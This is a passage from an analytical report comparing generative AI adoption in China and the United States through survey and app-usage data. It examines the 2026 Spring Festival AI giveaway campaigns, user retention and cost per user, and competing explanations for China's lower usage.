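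But this calculation assumes that the other respondents answered accurately and are typical of Chinese people without degrees. A retired farm worker who has signed up to answer online surveys is probably not a typical retired farm worker, and controls for age and education can't correct for that. They also can't fix a question that nine in ten Chinese employees could answer yes to before ChatGPT existed. Stanford HAI notes that people in emerging economies report the most AI use at work in the surveys, while population-level data show higher adoption in richer countries.

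### Trust, optimism and worry

Chinese respondents were far more positive about AI than Americans on nearly every question. These are Edelman's results from October 2025:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI | 87% | 32% |
| Embrace its growing use | 54% | 17% |
| Reject its growing use | 10% | 49% |
| Expect generative AI to leave "people like me" behind | 26% | 54% |

Trust in AI varied little by age in China, where 86% of people aged 55 or over trusted it. In the United States, only 40% of people under 35 did.

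Gillespie and colleagues found a smaller difference in trust, with average scores of 5.0 out of 7 in China and 3.8 in the United States. The average score for worry about AI was 2.6 in both countries in 2022, but by the end of 2024 it had fallen to 2.4 in China and risen to 3.0 in the United States. The study's summary for China, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), reports that 92% of respondents accepted or approved of AI and only 10% thought its risks outweighed its benefits, but 51% had experienced or seen harm from it, most often inaccurate results.

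In the AI Monitor survey, China and Indonesia had the highest shares of people who were excited about AI products, and fewer than half of respondents in either country were nervous about them. In China, 78% thought AI would reduce the time it takes to get things done, compared with 56% across all the countries surveyed.

Some of this enthusiasm may come from how people answer surveys. Edelman asked whom they trusted to tell the truth about generative AI, and at least 80% of Chinese respondents trusted each of the 11 groups listed, including chief executives (83%) and online influencers who talk about technology (84%). Among Americans, 27% trusted each of these two groups. Of the Chinese respondents who trusted AI, 85% agreed that it "is being forced upon me whether I want it or not". One would see results like these if many respondents tended to agree with whatever the pollster put to them,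 though people can also sincerely trust AI and feel that it is being forced on them, especially when so many apps have added AI features. This habit of agreeing has less effect on questions about how often people use AI, though they may still exaggerate to seem up to date.

Edelman also asked people who used AI less than once a month why they didn't use it more. In the United States, 70% cited trust or privacy, and 33% saw no need for AI. In China the figures were 43% and 17%. Lack of opportunity was a more common reason in China (23%) than in the United States (16%). Even the most reluctant people in the Chinese sample were mostly not hostile to AI, but this group must have been small because so many people in the sample used AI regularly.

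### How many Americans use AI

American pollsters and economists often survey AI use, and several use better samples than the online panels available in China. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a rise from a third of adults in 2024, though Pew changed the question in between. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), based on a poll conducted with the research group Epoch AI, gives the share who had used one in the past week. NORC's *AmeriSpeak AI Adoption Report* (2026) reports that 38% said they never used AI in everyday personal life, down from roughly half in April 2025. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026), based on a twice-monthly poll, reports the highest figure.

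| Survey | Dates | Sample | Who counts as a user | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | October to December 2025 | Ages 18–64 | People who use generative AI in or outside their job | 55.9% |
| NORC | 7 to 9 November 2025 | 1,090 adults | People who ever use AI for personal activities | Up to 62% |
| Pew Research Center | 17 to 23 February 2026 | 5,119 adults | People who ever use AI chatbots | About 50% |
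| Ipsos | 3 to 6 March 2026 | 2,021 adults | People who used an AI service in the past week | 50% |
| SSRS | 14 to 18 May 2026 | 1,030 adults | People who used an AI platform in the past week | 65% |

*65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026), a marketing trade press article from PPC Land, reports that the SSRS figure had risen 13 points from 52% in early February. The increase is probably not entirely real, because each figure could be off by three or four points with samples of about 1,000, and Bick and colleagues' rate rose only four points between the first and second quarters of 2026. The February figure fits the Ipsos poll well.

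Ipsos recruits its American panel by sampling home addresses, so people can't simply sign up. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), which covers a later wave of the same polling, explains that this reduces self-selection bias. The pollsters also put a made-up AI service on the list and removed anyone who claimed to have used it. Pew interviewed some of its respondents by telephone. Such precautions are one reason to trust the American figures more than the Chinese ones, but they can also distort international comparisons. In the survey for Google, for example, Ipsos used its address-based panel only in the United States and ordinary online panels everywhere else.

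All five figures are far above Microsoft's estimates for the United States, which were 28.3% in late 2025 and 31.3% in early 2026. In March, Ipsos (2026) found that 31% of U.S. adults had used ChatGPT in the past week, about the same as Microsoft's estimate for all AI tools combined that quarter. Microsoft's measure is therefore too low for the United States as well, even though its list of tools covers almost all of that market.

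### The gap on CNNIC's definition

Bick and colleagues' figure is the closest American counterpart to CNNIC's. They ask employed people "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and then ask about use outside the job, and they count anyone who says yes to either. Like CNNIC, they include any kind of generative AI used for any purpose, and they don't require weekly use. Pew asks only about chatbots, so CNNIC would count someone who uses AI only to edit photos, but Pew would not.

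The American rate of 55.9% is 13 points higher than CNNIC's 42.8% for December 2025, but CNNIC's rate includes children and the elderly, whom Bick and colleagues leave out.

CNNIC's age breakdown allows a fairer comparison. About 412 million of its 602 million users were between 20 and 59, out of roughly 750 million internet users of that age. If another 50 to 100 million people of that age were offline, the adoption rate for the whole age group was 48% to 52%, which reduces the American lead to between 4 and 8 points. The lead would be slightly larger if the Chinese figure included people in their early sixties, as the American one does.

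Pew's survey shows a somewhat larger gap because it includes older people, and few older people in China use AI. CNNIC's figures imply that about 40% of Chinese people aged 20 or over used generative AI in late 2025, compared with about half of American adults two months later.

The remaining differences between the surveys could make the true gap larger or smaller than it appears. CNNIC counts anyone who used AI once in six months, while an American who tried a chatbot once in July might well answer no to "Do you use Generative AI?", so the American figure may be too low. But Bick and colleagues survey people online and CNNIC telephones them, so the American sample may contain more people who are comfortable with technology.

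The American lead on these measures was much larger a year earlier, when 46.3% of working-age Americans and 17.7% of China's population used generative AI. The lead may have shrunk further between late 2025 and mid-2026. CNNIC's estimate of the number of users in China rose by at least 16% in the first half of 2026. If use grew by the same proportion at every age, about 58% of Chinese people aged 20 to 59 were using generative AI by June, compared with 61.8% of working-age Americans in the second quarter.

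Microsoft estimated a gap of 12 points for late 2025, with much lower rates of use in both countries. By its estimate, Americans were 1.7 times as likely as Chinese people to use generative AI. Comparing CNNIC's count for China with Bick and colleagues' survey for the United States makes working-age Americans only about 1.1 times as likely. Microsoft's figure was about half the survey rate in the United States but only a third of it in China, as one would expect if Microsoft's records miss people who use Doubao on their phones.

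## App activity before, during and after the holiday

Microsoft's records mostly miss phones, but counts of people who open the apps include them, and some of these counts are daily. They show that the giveaways brought tens of millions of people to Qwen and Yuanbao in February 2026. Yuanbao lost most of its new daily users within weeks. Qwen eventually lost about two thirds of its gain, but in September it still had five times as many daily users as in January. Doubao gained far more users than either, although ByteDance apparently spent less than Alibaba.

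### Company announcements and outside estimates

Some of the figures come from the companies, which can count their own accounts exactly but choose when to announce the totals. Tencent announced on 18 February that Yuanbao had passed 50 million daily users and reached 114 million monthly users, according to Pekingnology. The announcement came in the week of Yuanbao's peak. Alibaba had not published a daily count for Qwen by late March, Michigan Public reports.

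Most other figures are estimates by analytics firms, mainly QuestMobile. These firms don't have the companies' internal records, and their estimates often differ. QuestMobile put Yuanbao's peak at 40.5 million daily users, about a fifth below Tencent's figure. Pan and Goh, writing for Reuters, cite another tracker, AICPB, which put daily users at 20 million in early February. QuestMobile's average for January was about 7 million. The start of Tencent's campaign on 1 February may explain part of that difference, but probably not all.

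The firms also count different things. For June 2026, QuestMobile counted 382 million monthly users of the Doubao app, while a third firm, Xsignal, counted 528 million for the app and website together. The difference is largest for Ernie. Baidu's 202 million monthly users used Ernie inside its search engine, while QuestMobile counted at most 3.4 million weekly users of the separate Ernie app during the holiday, according to Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026), which summarizes a review by the investment bank Morgan Stanley.

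Daily, weekly and monthly counts can give very different impressions of the same campaign. QuestMobile counted 165 million weekly users of Qwen for 9 to 15 February, though the app never had more than 73.5 million users on a single day. Someone who ordered a free tea one Tuesday in February and then deleted the app counts as a daily user only for that Tuesday, but as a monthly user for all of February. Monthly counts therefore make a giveaway look most successful, while daily counts are better evidence of a habit.

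### Why the apps' users can't be added together

In September 2026, QuestMobile counted 419 million monthly users for Doubao, 158 million for Qwen and 123 million for DeepSeek (杨, 2026, *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*). These add up to 700 million, more than the 546 million QuestMobile counted for all "AI-native" apps, meaning apps built around AI.

The extra 154 million comes from counting people once for each app they use. Someone who uses all three is counted two extra times, so at least 77 million people must have used two or three of the apps that month. The real number is probably a good deal higher, because some of the 546 million use only Yuanbao, Kimi or another app.

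QuestMobile also counted 639 million users of AI plug-ins inside other apps and 783 million users of phone makers' AI. Adding these to the users of AI-native apps gives nearly 2 billion, in a country of 1.41 billion people. QuestMobile's total for general assistants of all kinds should count each person once, but at 1.157 billion it still exceeds the 1.125 billion people CNNIC counted as online in December 2025. Many phone assistants now offer unrequested suggestions, so a large part of this total may be people who never meant to use AI.

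The AI-native total is more useful, since it covers people who opened an AI app. It had grown by 82.1% in a year, so it must have been about 300 million in September 2025. Microsoft's estimate for that half-year works out at about 160 million users of any generative AI. QuestMobile may count a person with two phones twice, since *Monthly App Tracker* (Shi and Guo, 2026), a report from the bank Nomura, gives 1.28 billion monthly smartphone users, 14% more than CNNIC's number of people online. Reducing the 300 million in proportion still leaves about 264 million. The app data therefore support the view that Microsoft's figure for China is much too low. They also fit reasonably well with the 518 million people who told CNNIC they had used an AI app in the past six months, since many of them would not open one every month.

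### Doubao in China and ChatGPT in the United States

The Wire China states that China's top AI products have fewer regular users than America's, which is correct for worldwide totals. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, while Doubao had 253 million at its holiday peak.

In a March 2026 Ipsos survey, 31% of US adults said they had used ChatGPT in the past week, which comes to roughly 84 million of about 270 million adults. Doubao therefore had two to three times as many weekly users in China as ChatGPT had in the United States, but they were a smaller share of the population.

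| App and country | Period | Users | Share of the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, United States | One week in March 2026 | 84 million | 24% |
| Doubao, China | Average week, early 2026 | 179 million | 13% |
| Doubao, China | Week of 16 to 22 February 2026 | 253 million | 18% |
| Doubao, China | Month of March 2026 | 345 million | 24% |

In March, Doubao reached about the same share of people in a month as ChatGPT did in a week. The American figure leaves out everyone under 18, so the real gap may have been wider. It may also have been narrower, because QuestMobile's figures for Doubao leave out its website and survey respondents may exaggerate how often they use AI.

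By autumn, Doubao's weekly reach in China may have been closer to ChatGPT's in America. Doubao had 181 million daily and 419 million monthly users on 30 September, so its weekly users must have been between 13% and 30% of China's population. Early in the year, it had a little over twice as many weekly users as daily ones. Doubling the September daily figure gives about 360 million people, or 26%. That is slightly above ChatGPT's American share in March, but ChatGPT may have grown since then.

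### The peaks in February

Before the holiday, Doubao was far ahead of every rival except DeepSeek. It had about 170 million monthly and 155 million weekly users in late 2025, according to Pekingnology. The two figures probably come from different months, since it would be unusual for nine in ten monthly users to open an app every week. DeepSeek had roughly 140 million monthly users at the start of 2026, according to Xsignal. Qwen had 72 million, and very few of them opened it on any given day.

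The table shows QuestMobile's daily users in millions. The monthly averages come from Shi and Guo, the peaks from Wallstreetcn, and the September figures from 杨.

| App | January average | February average | Peak day | 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 74.5 | 95.8 | 144.5 (16 February) | 181 |
| Qwen | 5.7 | 38 | 73.5 (7 February) | 29 |
| Yuanbao | 7.0 | 17.2 | 40.5 (16 February) | – |
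| Ernie (separate app) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | – |

Qwen rose fastest. It went from about 7 million daily users to 58 million on 6 February, when the free drinks began. A day later it was only about 5 million behind Doubao, which had 78.7 million according to Caixin. (Wallstreetcn puts Qwen at 17 million daily users before the event, but it gives the same number as Qwen's weekly average, so one of the two is probably a mistake.)

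Most people who opened Qwen on the first day didn't take part in the promotion. QuestMobile counted 14.8 million participants among 58.5 million users. Even if none of the 7 million regular users took part, at least 37 million newcomers opened the app but weren't counted as participants. Some had probably failed to order because of the outages, and others may just have been curious.

Alibaba's own totals for the campaign are larger because they cover many days. By 17 February, more than 130 million people had used Qwen's shopping features. By 23 February they had placed about 200 million orders, roughly one and a half each, and about half were for drinks. Orders averaged 17 million a day in the first week and about 7 million a day after that. A customer who placed one or two orders, mostly at Alibaba's expense, had tried AI shopping but had hardly made it a habit.

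Alipay's figures are similar. More than 100 million people had used its AI Pay service by the end of the holiday, and the service handled over 120 million transactions in February, barely more than one per user, according to China Daily's *AI-supported services score big in holiday season* (2026). Many of these people were presumably Qwen's customers, since Qwen takes payment through Alipay, so adding the 100 million to the 130 million would count them twice.

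Doubao grew later, from about 84 million daily users on 10 February to more than 100 million in the following days and 144.5 million on the night of the gala. Yuanbao peaked the same day.

People who came for the giveaways didn't stay in the apps for long. Average daily time per user on Qwen fell from 6.3 minutes before the campaign to 3 minutes in the week of the gala, which is about enough time to choose a drink and pay for it. Doubao's average fell less, from 10.2 to 8.7 minutes. These averages drop when many light users arrive at once, so existing users may have been chatting as much as before.

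### What remained by the autumn

The first assessments of retention, the share of new users who still use an app after a given time, were made too early, while Qwen's giveaway was still running. Alibaba extended its vouchers to 23 February, then to the 28th and finally to 3 March. In its review at the start of March, Morgan Stanley ranked Qwen first for retention, Doubao second and Yuanbao last, but acknowledged this overlap. AICPB also found that Qwen had suffered the smallest drop by 21 February, when it still had 22 million daily users.

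AICPB must also have estimated a much lower peak for Qwen than QuestMobile did. A fall from 73.5 million to 22 million would be 70%, which could hardly be the smallest drop of the three.

QuestMobile's later figures for monthly users, in millions, are a better test. The March figures come from 每日新闻摘录's *豆包月活3.45亿一家独大！稳居AI应用榜首* (2026) and the June figures from 三言财经's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026).

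| App | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 345 | 382 | 419 |
| Qwen | 166 | 167 | 158 |
| DeepSeek | 127 | 130 | 123 |

Doubao kept growing after the holiday. By September it may have had more daily users than the 181 million QuestMobile counted, since TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026) puts the number above 200 million.

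Qwen's monthly users fell well below their February peak but stayed far above their January level. According to Xsignal figures published by the Beijing News reporters 杜 and 罗 (2026) in *AI App半年考*, Qwen grew from 72 million monthly users in January to 322 million in February, then fell to between 170 and 190 million after the campaign. It passed 200 million in June and fell back to 177 million in July. The July figure was about 105 million higher than January's, equal to 42% of the 250 million users gained in February. Some of these may be people who joined in the spring and replaced others who had left.

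Many of Qwen's remaining users open it only occasionally. On the last day of September, 18% of its monthly users opened the app, compared with 43% for Doubao. If that day was typical, the average Qwen user opened it on five or six days in the month and the average Doubao user on 13. QuestMobile's figures, reported by 李 (2026) in *AI入口大战，QuestMobile：豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次、时长第一*, also show that people used Qwen less often. Users opened Doubao 72 times a month, DeepSeek about 66 times and Qwen fewer than 20 times. DeepSeek's users also spent slightly more time in the app than Doubao's, though DeepSeek had offered them no red packets.

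Yuanbao did worst of the three big campaigners. Its daily user count fell back almost to its earlier level soon after the holiday. By June it had 79 million monthly users on Xsignal's figures, nearly 40% below February. *AI应用月报* (杜, 罗 and 任, 2026) reports that it lost more users in July and August. It still had 38.7 uses per person in September, about twice as many as Qwen, so the users who stayed were fairly active.

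Chinascope reports a much lower figure for the campaigns as a whole, with only 12% to 13% of users left after 30 days. It attributes this to unnamed "industry data", so the figure may be unreliable, but it may not conflict with Qwen's 42%. Retention after 30 days often means the share of new users who open the app on the 30th day itself. Someone who opens Qwen once a week would usually be missed by that measure but still count as a monthly user. If 12% to 13% of the 250 million people Qwen gained in February had opened it on a given day in March, that would be about 30 million, close to the 29 million daily users it had in September.

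网易's *春节流量狂欢退潮，头部大模型下载量普遍下滑，“AI+电商”成新增长极* (2026) reported that downloads of the leading AI apps generally fell in the second quarter. Falling downloads are weaker evidence that people stopped using the apps, because someone who installed Qwen in February has no reason to download it again in May.

### The cost of each user who stayed

Dividing a campaign's cost by the rise in users since January gives a rough cost per retained user, but the campaign costs are uncertain. Alibaba announced a budget of 3 billion yuan, but Morgan Stanley estimates that it spent more than 5 billion, and Diandian cites an estimate of 6 billion by the research firm DataEye. Morgan Stanley's figure assumes that all 200 million orders used a full 25-yuan voucher, which seems unlikely, though Alibaba probably exceeded its budget after extending the offer so many times. DataEye estimates that Doubao's campaign cost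 1.5 to 2 billion yuan.

| App | Estimated cost | Measure | Rise in users | Cost per added user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3 to 6 billion yuan | Daily users, January to 30 September | 23 million | 130 to 260 yuan |
| Qwen | 3 to 6 billion yuan | Monthly users, January to July | 105 million | 29 to 57 yuan |
| Doubao | 1.5 to 2 billion yuan | Daily users, January to 30 September | 107 million | 14 to 19 yuan |

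Alibaba's announced budget works out to about 21 yuan for each of the 140 million people who had made a first purchase through Qwen by the end of February, but about 130 yuan for each additional daily user. The second figure makes the campaign look much less of a bargain, though it could still be worthwhile if these users go on to book flights and hotels through the app.

The result for Doubao is too favorable, because much of its growth came months after the gala and is hard to credit to a prize draw in February. Yuanbao may have had almost no lasting gain. If it kept 2 million extra daily users, which is only a guess, each cost Tencent 500 yuan. Baidu spent 500 million yuan, and its separate Ernie app gained about 100,000 daily users in February, which works out to 5,000 yuan each. That figure is unfair to Baidu, because people could also collect its red packets in the main Baidu app, and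 this count doesn't include them.

### New models in the same weeks

All these calculations compare an app's users before and after the holiday, so they can't separate the effect of the giveaways from that of anything else that happened in between. ByteDance released its video model Seedance 2.0 on 12 February and an upgrade of its chatbot, Doubao 2.0, on the 14th, two days before the gala. Alibaba released a new model, Qwen3.5-Plus, in the same weeks, according to Caixin Global (2026). Someone who first opened Doubao on 16 February might have done so to win a prize or because they had seen a friend's AI video.

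A new model can attract users by itself. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in mid-July, and *AI App月报* (杜 and 罗, 2026) reports that Kimi's monthly users rose by 62% that month, from about 26 million to 42 million. The company had to stop taking new subscribers because it was short of computing power. But a launch doesn't always have this effect. ByteDance also put Seedance 2.0 into its video app Jimeng, whose monthly users grew by only 3% in February.

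Qwen gained about 50 million daily users on the day the free drinks began. No improvement in the model would do that overnight, so the vouchers almost certainly caused the peak. The reason about 23 million extra people were opening Qwen each day in September is much harder to determine, because the app had by then gone through months of other changes.

DeepSeek ran no giveaway, so it offers a partial comparison. Its monthly users had returned to about their January level by July, while Qwen's had more than doubled. If Qwen would otherwise have stayed flat too, the campaign and the new model together account for all 105 million of its added monthly users. If Qwen would otherwise have grown at the same rate as AI-native apps in general, it would have reached about 97 million by July, and the campaign and the new model account for the remaining 80 million. That 97 million may be too high, because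 the giveaways contributed to the general growth.

Alibaba could have measured the vouchers' lasting effect by withholding them from a random group of customers and checking in September how many people in each group still used Qwen. If it ran such a test, it doesn't seem to have published the result. The effect on Doubao is even harder to measure, because anyone in the country could watch the gala. The annual growth rate in 洞见新研社's *2026，千问元宝静悄悄* (2026) implies that Doubao already had about 140 million monthly users in June 2025. That number rose to about 170 million by late 2025, then doubled by March 2026. The holiday coincided with much faster growth, but the prizes, the television exposure and the new models all arrived within five days of one another, so their effects are hard to separate.

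## Explanations for low use

A giveaway can raise AI use permanently only if it removes whatever was keeping people away. The Wire China attributes low use to weak demand, but income, age, education, scarce computing power and the kinds of jobs people do could also matter. The size of the gap with the United States depends on the measure. In late 2025 it was 12 percentage points in Microsoft's figures, but only 4 to 8 points in the closest survey comparison of working-age adults.

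### Demand or supply

Billman rules out poor quality as the reason few people use the tools, and concludes that demand must be weak. The evidence of quality is that DeepSeek and Qwen have more Hugging Face downloads than well-known British and American image generators.

A download on Hugging Face means that a programmer or a program copied a model's files. A start-up in Berlin might download Qwen 50 times for testing and serve nobody in China, while a Chinese hospital might download DeepSeek once and serve a million patients. Someone who uses Doubao on a phone never visits the site. The download figures could therefore be the same whether 10% or 60% of Chinese people used chatbots.

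The elimination also leaves out people who have never heard of the product. According to CNNIC's November 2024 report, about 350 million people in China had heard of generative AI products in June 2024, and 230 million had used one. Two thirds of those who had heard of the products had therefore tried one, while about a billion people had not heard of them. The same survey found that 7.0% of internet users had used ChatGPT, despite restrictions on American AI services in China, compared with 11.5% for Ernie.

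Use rose when the available chatbots improved. Both Microsoft's estimate and CNNIC's count more than doubled after DeepSeek released its free and much better chatbot. AI use also rose in South Korea, by almost five percentage points in the second half of 2025, which Microsoft attributes partly to the models' better Korean. Microsoft reports that ChatGPT's free model once scored 16 on a benchmark based on the Korean university entrance exam, and that later models scored 75 and then 100.

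Billman could fairly reply that supply was no longer a problem by 2026, so the remaining non-users are people whom a good free chatbot failed to attract. But lack of interest is common in the United States too. About half of American adults never use a chatbot, and Pew Research Center (2026) found that 60% of them, or about 30% of all adults, give lack of interest as a major reason. For weak demand to explain the gap between the countries, Chinese non-users would have to be even less interested. Edelman's survey suggests the opposite, though its sample of reluctant Chinese people was small and unrepresentative.

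Giveaways are better suited to changing indifference than any other proposed cause of low use. A voucher can get an indifferent person to open an app once, and the publicity tells others that the app exists, but people still have to find it useful to keep using it. Microsoft says that millions of people in South Korea first tried ChatGPT in April 2025 to make pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, and that many went on to try other features. They came for something the AI could do, whereas Qwen's new customers came for tea, which they could already order without Qwen.

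### Income

People in richer countries use AI more. Misra and colleagues ranked countries by GDP per person and by Microsoft's estimate of AI use, and found a correlation of 0.83 between the rankings, where 1 would mean they were identical and 0 that they were unrelated.

China is a middle-income country, so the fairest comparison is with other middle-income countries. The table takes the incomes and the rates for people online from Misra and colleagues, and the two half-yearly rates from Microsoft.

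| Country | GDP per person | AI use, first half of 2025 | AI use, second half of 2025 | AI use among people online, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | $10,295 | 15.6% | 17.1% | 18.3% |
| Malaysia | $11,379 | 18.3% | 19.7% | 18.6% |
| China | $12,614 | 15.4% | 16.3% | 16.7% |
| Kazakhstan | $12,919 | 12.7% | 13.7% | 13.5% |
| Mexico | $13,790 | 16.7% | 17.8% | 20.4% |

AI use in China was 0.4 points below the average of the other four in the first half of 2025 and 0.8 points below it in the second. Adding Serbia, Argentina, the Dominican Republic and Russia, which have similar incomes, puts China 0.9 points below the average in the first half. So China's use is roughly what its income would predict, or slightly lower. Most of the 12-point gap with the United States is the usual difference between a rich country and a middle-income one. The United States is below the trend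 for its income, so income alone would predict a larger gap.

The 0.83 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because it comes from countries whose incomes range from about $200 per person in Burundi to over $100,000 in Ireland. Among the nine middle-income countries, use ranges from 7.6% in Russia to 22.0% in the Dominican Republic, which is poorer than Russia. Microsoft also adjusts its estimates for the number of computers in each country, and rich countries have more computers, so the method itself produces part of the correlation.

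Microsoft's omission of Doubao also affects the comparison with countries that have similar incomes. People in Brazil and Mexico mostly have the same chatbots available as Americans, and Microsoft tracks those. China would have overtaken Malaysia in late 2025 with about 33 million more users, a fifth of Doubao's monthly users. If Microsoft counted every chatbot, China would probably rank above most countries with similar incomes.

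The main chatbots are free, so income must affect AI use through something other than price. Microsoft attributes low use in poorer countries to unreliable electricity, poor internet access and a lack of digital skills. The first two are not big problems in China, where 5G reaches 95% of villages and the cost of broadband has fallen from 17.9% of rural disposable income to 2.6% in ten years, according to CNNIC. Digital skills and access to computers and office jobs are more plausible links between income and AI use.

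Giveaways can't raise a country's income or make chatbots cheaper, since the chatbots are already free. A 25-yuan voucher might mean more to people on low incomes, but they would then have a reason to claim it whether or not they had any use for a chatbot.

### Age, schooling and the countryside

According to CNNIC, about 800 million people in China had not used generative AI in the second half of 2025. Roughly 279 million of them were offline, and 523 million were online.

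CNNIC asks people aged six or over who are offline why they don't use the internet, and lets them give more than one reason:

- 47.9% don't know how to use a computer or the internet.
- 30.2% have too little schooling, for example because they don't know pinyin, the system for typing Chinese with Latin letters.
- 19.5% have no device.
- 19.2% say they are too old or too young.
- 14.0% don't need it or aren't interested.

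Lack of skill is therefore a much more common reason than lack of interest. This is evidence against weak demand as an explanation, but only for the third of non-users who are offline. Non-users who are already online may well have different reasons.

CNNIC found that only about 11% of people aged 60 or over used generative AI. Excluding them raises its national rate from 42.8% to about 51%. But their low use can hardly explain Microsoft's 16.3% rate, which already excludes everyone over 64.

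Lower internet access in rural areas is only a limited explanation for China's low AI use. In December 2025, 69.5% of rural residents were online, compared with 85.1% of urban residents. If rural access rose to the urban level and the new internet users were as likely to use AI as existing ones, China would gain about 38 million AI users, or 2.7% of its population. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the last people to get online tend to have the fewest digital skills. Among internet users, only 33.2% in rural areas are proficient in at least one of the digital skills CNNIC asks about, such as copying and pasting or installing software, compared with 57.8% in urban areas. CNNIC's profile of AI users doesn't separate rural from urban users, so the effect of this skills gap on AI use is unclear.

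Schooling matters more, though its effect has weakened. About 71% of college-educated internet users used generative AI in late 2025, compared with 46% of other internet users, assuming that 29% of internet users had a college education, as CNNIC's figures for the previous year imply. A year earlier the rates were 47.0% and 12.6%. Schoolchildren did much of the catching up, and without people under 20 the 46% falls to about 35%.

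If half of China's internet users had a college education and the rate of AI use within each education group stayed the same, the national rate would rise by about four percentage points. That is as large as the low end of the survey gap with the United States, where more people have been to college. But the estimate assumes that education itself leads people to use AI, and graduates may use it more because they are more likely to have desk jobs.

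These barriers were already easing before the giveaways. The number of AI users aged 60 or over rose by 9.4 million (44%) in the second half of 2025, to 30.9 million. CNNIC expects AI to help people who struggle with the internet, since someone who can't type pinyin can speak to a chatbot or show it a photo.

A giveaway can help people who lack digital skills if it gets someone to teach them. Qwen's referral vouchers and Yuanbao's group chats both gave grandchildren a reason to show their grandparents how the apps worked. When CNNIC asked people who were offline what would get them online, the most common answer was easier contact with family, at 23.3%, while 17.6% chose free training. But people without smartphones can't claim vouchers in an app, so the campaigns couldn't directly reach most of the people with the fewest skills.

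### Computing power

Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Wire China that they were "squeezing out more efficiency out of much less compute" and still keeping pace. If he's right, the shortage hadn't yet made Chinese models much worse. The United States has three quarters of the world's computing capacity, but that share overstates the difference for consumers because American companies use it to serve customers around the world.

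If the shortage were holding down the number of users, there should be signs such as waiting lists, strict limits or frequent breakdowns. The clear cases in 2026 are Qwen's outages on 6 February and Moonshot AI's halt to new subscriptions in July. Both followed a sudden rush of users, so they show that a shortage can limit growth at a peak, but they don't explain why so many people had never tried a chatbot.

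The giveaways are evidence against a shortage of computing power as the main explanation for low use. Companies without spare capacity would have little reason to pay people to use their chatbots, as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all did. CNNIC also reports that China's daily use of tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process, passed 30 trillion in June 2025, more than 300 times the level a year and a half earlier. Use could hardly have grown that fast if computing power had been the main limit.

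The shortage could still reduce use in less visible ways. Companies might give free users a weaker model, or limit video generation and agents, which need much more computing power than a short answer. Disappointed users might not come back. This is plausible, but there seems to be no evidence of how many people have given up on Chinese chatbots for this reason.

A giveaway can only worsen a computing shortage, because it brings in more users at once and spends money that could have bought computers.

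### Office work

Many people first find AI useful for office work, such as writing reports, summarizing meetings or fixing spreadsheets. A country that has fewer office jobs and whose employers buy less software would therefore have fewer AI users, even if its office workers were as keen on AI as American office workers.

Chinese people rely less on computers than on phones. According to CNNIC, 99.6% of internet users go online by phone, 32.5% by desktop computer and 31.2% by laptop. Even if nobody used both a desktop and a laptop, 36% of internet users, or over 400 million people, would go online with neither. Only 17.6% say they are proficient with spreadsheets or similar data tools, and another 25.3% say they know the basics.

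Users' occupations also fit this explanation. Company managers and staff, professional and technical workers, and government employees together make up 29.0% of generative AI users, slightly less than students alone.

None of this shows how much office work contributes to the gap. Measuring that would require the share of office workers who use AI, but CNNIC reports the share of AI users who are office workers. Its user survey also doesn't cover what employers spend on software. The explanation is probably strongest for Microsoft's figure, which is based on Windows computers, because a shortage of desk jobs lowers that estimate even when people use AI on their phones instead.

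Employers can raise AI use much more easily than a holiday promotion can. Tencent added AI search, summaries and bots to its workplace messaging app in August 2025, and the rival app DingTalk added AI note-taking. Staff at companies that use these apps get AI without looking for it. A free drink from a promotion might lead an office worker to try Qwen, but it doesn't give a use for AI to a courier or bricklayer who has no reports to write.

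### Reports of rapid uptake

Some reporters who looked at China in 2026 saw no reluctance to use AI. *Americans are busy getting angry and throwing a fit about AI* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, describes people using AI to plan trips, order food and hail rides. Around 50 people waited outside a technology company in Beijing for help installing OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a laptop. One of them, a 41-year-old human resources manager, said she was worried about falling behind. A 64-year-old retired engineer in Shanghai had been using Doubao and Kimi since they came out.

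The report's statistics are less independent than they look. The figure of more than 600 million users comes from CNNIC. Chan also reports that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in weekly token use on OpenRouter, a service that connects software to different AI models. Like Hugging Face data, OpenRouter data mainly reflects developers' choices, so it provides little evidence of how the Chinese public uses AI.

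China gained 353 million AI users in 2025, before the holiday campaigns began, according to CNNIC. Such rapid growth is compatible with a lower rate of use than in the United States, but it is much harder to reconcile with weak demand. Companies were already advertising their chatbots that year, but so many people probably would not have tried AI if most of the public had needed cash to do so.

People waited to install OpenClaw without the offer of a voucher, even though the authorities had warned that such agents could leak their data. This is good evidence of enthusiasm among city dwellers with laptops, but it doesn't help much to explain why 523 million internet users hadn't used generative AI by late 2025. CNNIC hasn't published a survey of their reasons.
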